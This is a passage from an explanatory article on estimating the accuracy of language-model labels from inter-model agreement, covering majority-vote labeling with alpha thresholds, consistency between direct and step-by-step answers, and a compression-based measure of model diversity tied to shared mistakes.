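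The size of the gap depends on how reliable the human labels are. Before their discussion, the two researchers had a kappa of only 0.588, so the models matched the final labels about as well as the researchers had matched each other. Cohn and colleagues also deliberately chose many excerpts from the categories that were hardest to tell apart, so agreement might overestimate accuracy by less on ordinary excerpts.

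Still, the result is a problem for fixed agreement thresholds. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) propose labeling large text collections by a majority vote of 10 to 15 models. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but works for more than two raters. They advise improving the prompt or changing the models if alpha is 0.6 or lower, and they take a value above 0.8 to indicate strong reliability. The three tutoring models had an alpha of 0.769, which would pass the lower threshold despite their shared bias.

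The majority vote worked well on some of the tasks that de-Marcos and colleagues tested. With eleven models, it reached an F1 score of 0.987 when sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 types. It was less accurate at judging why one scientific paper cites another. The researchers do not assume that agreement proves the labels correct, and they recommend comparing a sample with human labels where possible.

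### Asking the same question in two ways

Repeated samples can all contain the same mistake because they answer the same question. Bottman and colleagues instead compared a model's direct answer with the answer it reached through simpler questions. For example, a model can answer "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?" directly, or first work out who was president and then name his wife. A model that knows the separate facts but cannot combine them may give two different answers.

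The experiment covered twelve models and four sets of multi-step questions, which people had broken down into steps. On each set, models whose direct and step-by-step answers matched more often tended to be more accurate, with correlations from 0.86 to 0.94. Ordinary self-consistency ranked the models less reliably, since its correlation with accuracy was about as high on two of the sets but only about 0.45 on the other two.

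Bottman and colleagues fitted a line to eleven models and used it to predict the accuracy of the twelfth. The average error was 3.0 points, compared with 4.6 for self-consistency based on ten samples. These estimates are good, but scoring the eleven models requires the correct answers. The twelfth model answered the same questions, so anyone with the correct answers could have measured its accuracy directly. The method would save labeling only if a line fitted to one set of questions also worked on another, which Bottman and colleagues did not test.

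### Choosing models with different mistakes

Since identical mistakes inflate agreement, choosing models that make different mistakes may help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify such models without labels. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together instead of separately. A larger saving means the texts share more patterns. They then adjusted the result for how often each model used particular characters.

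They compared this measure with the models' shared mistakes on ten other benchmarks. Their score for shared mistakes is 0 when two models give the same wrong answers only as often as chance predicts. The score averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.086 for the least similar, so even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than expected by chance. The relationship had the same direction on all ten benchmarks after they accounted for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning, but it was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.216.

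Tieman and Markou did not test whether dissimilar models give better accuracy estimates. By the formula above, agreement would fall if the models made fewer identical mistakes and nothing else changed. That would improve the estimates for the American voter files, where agreement was too high, but worsen those for Bihar, where it was too low.
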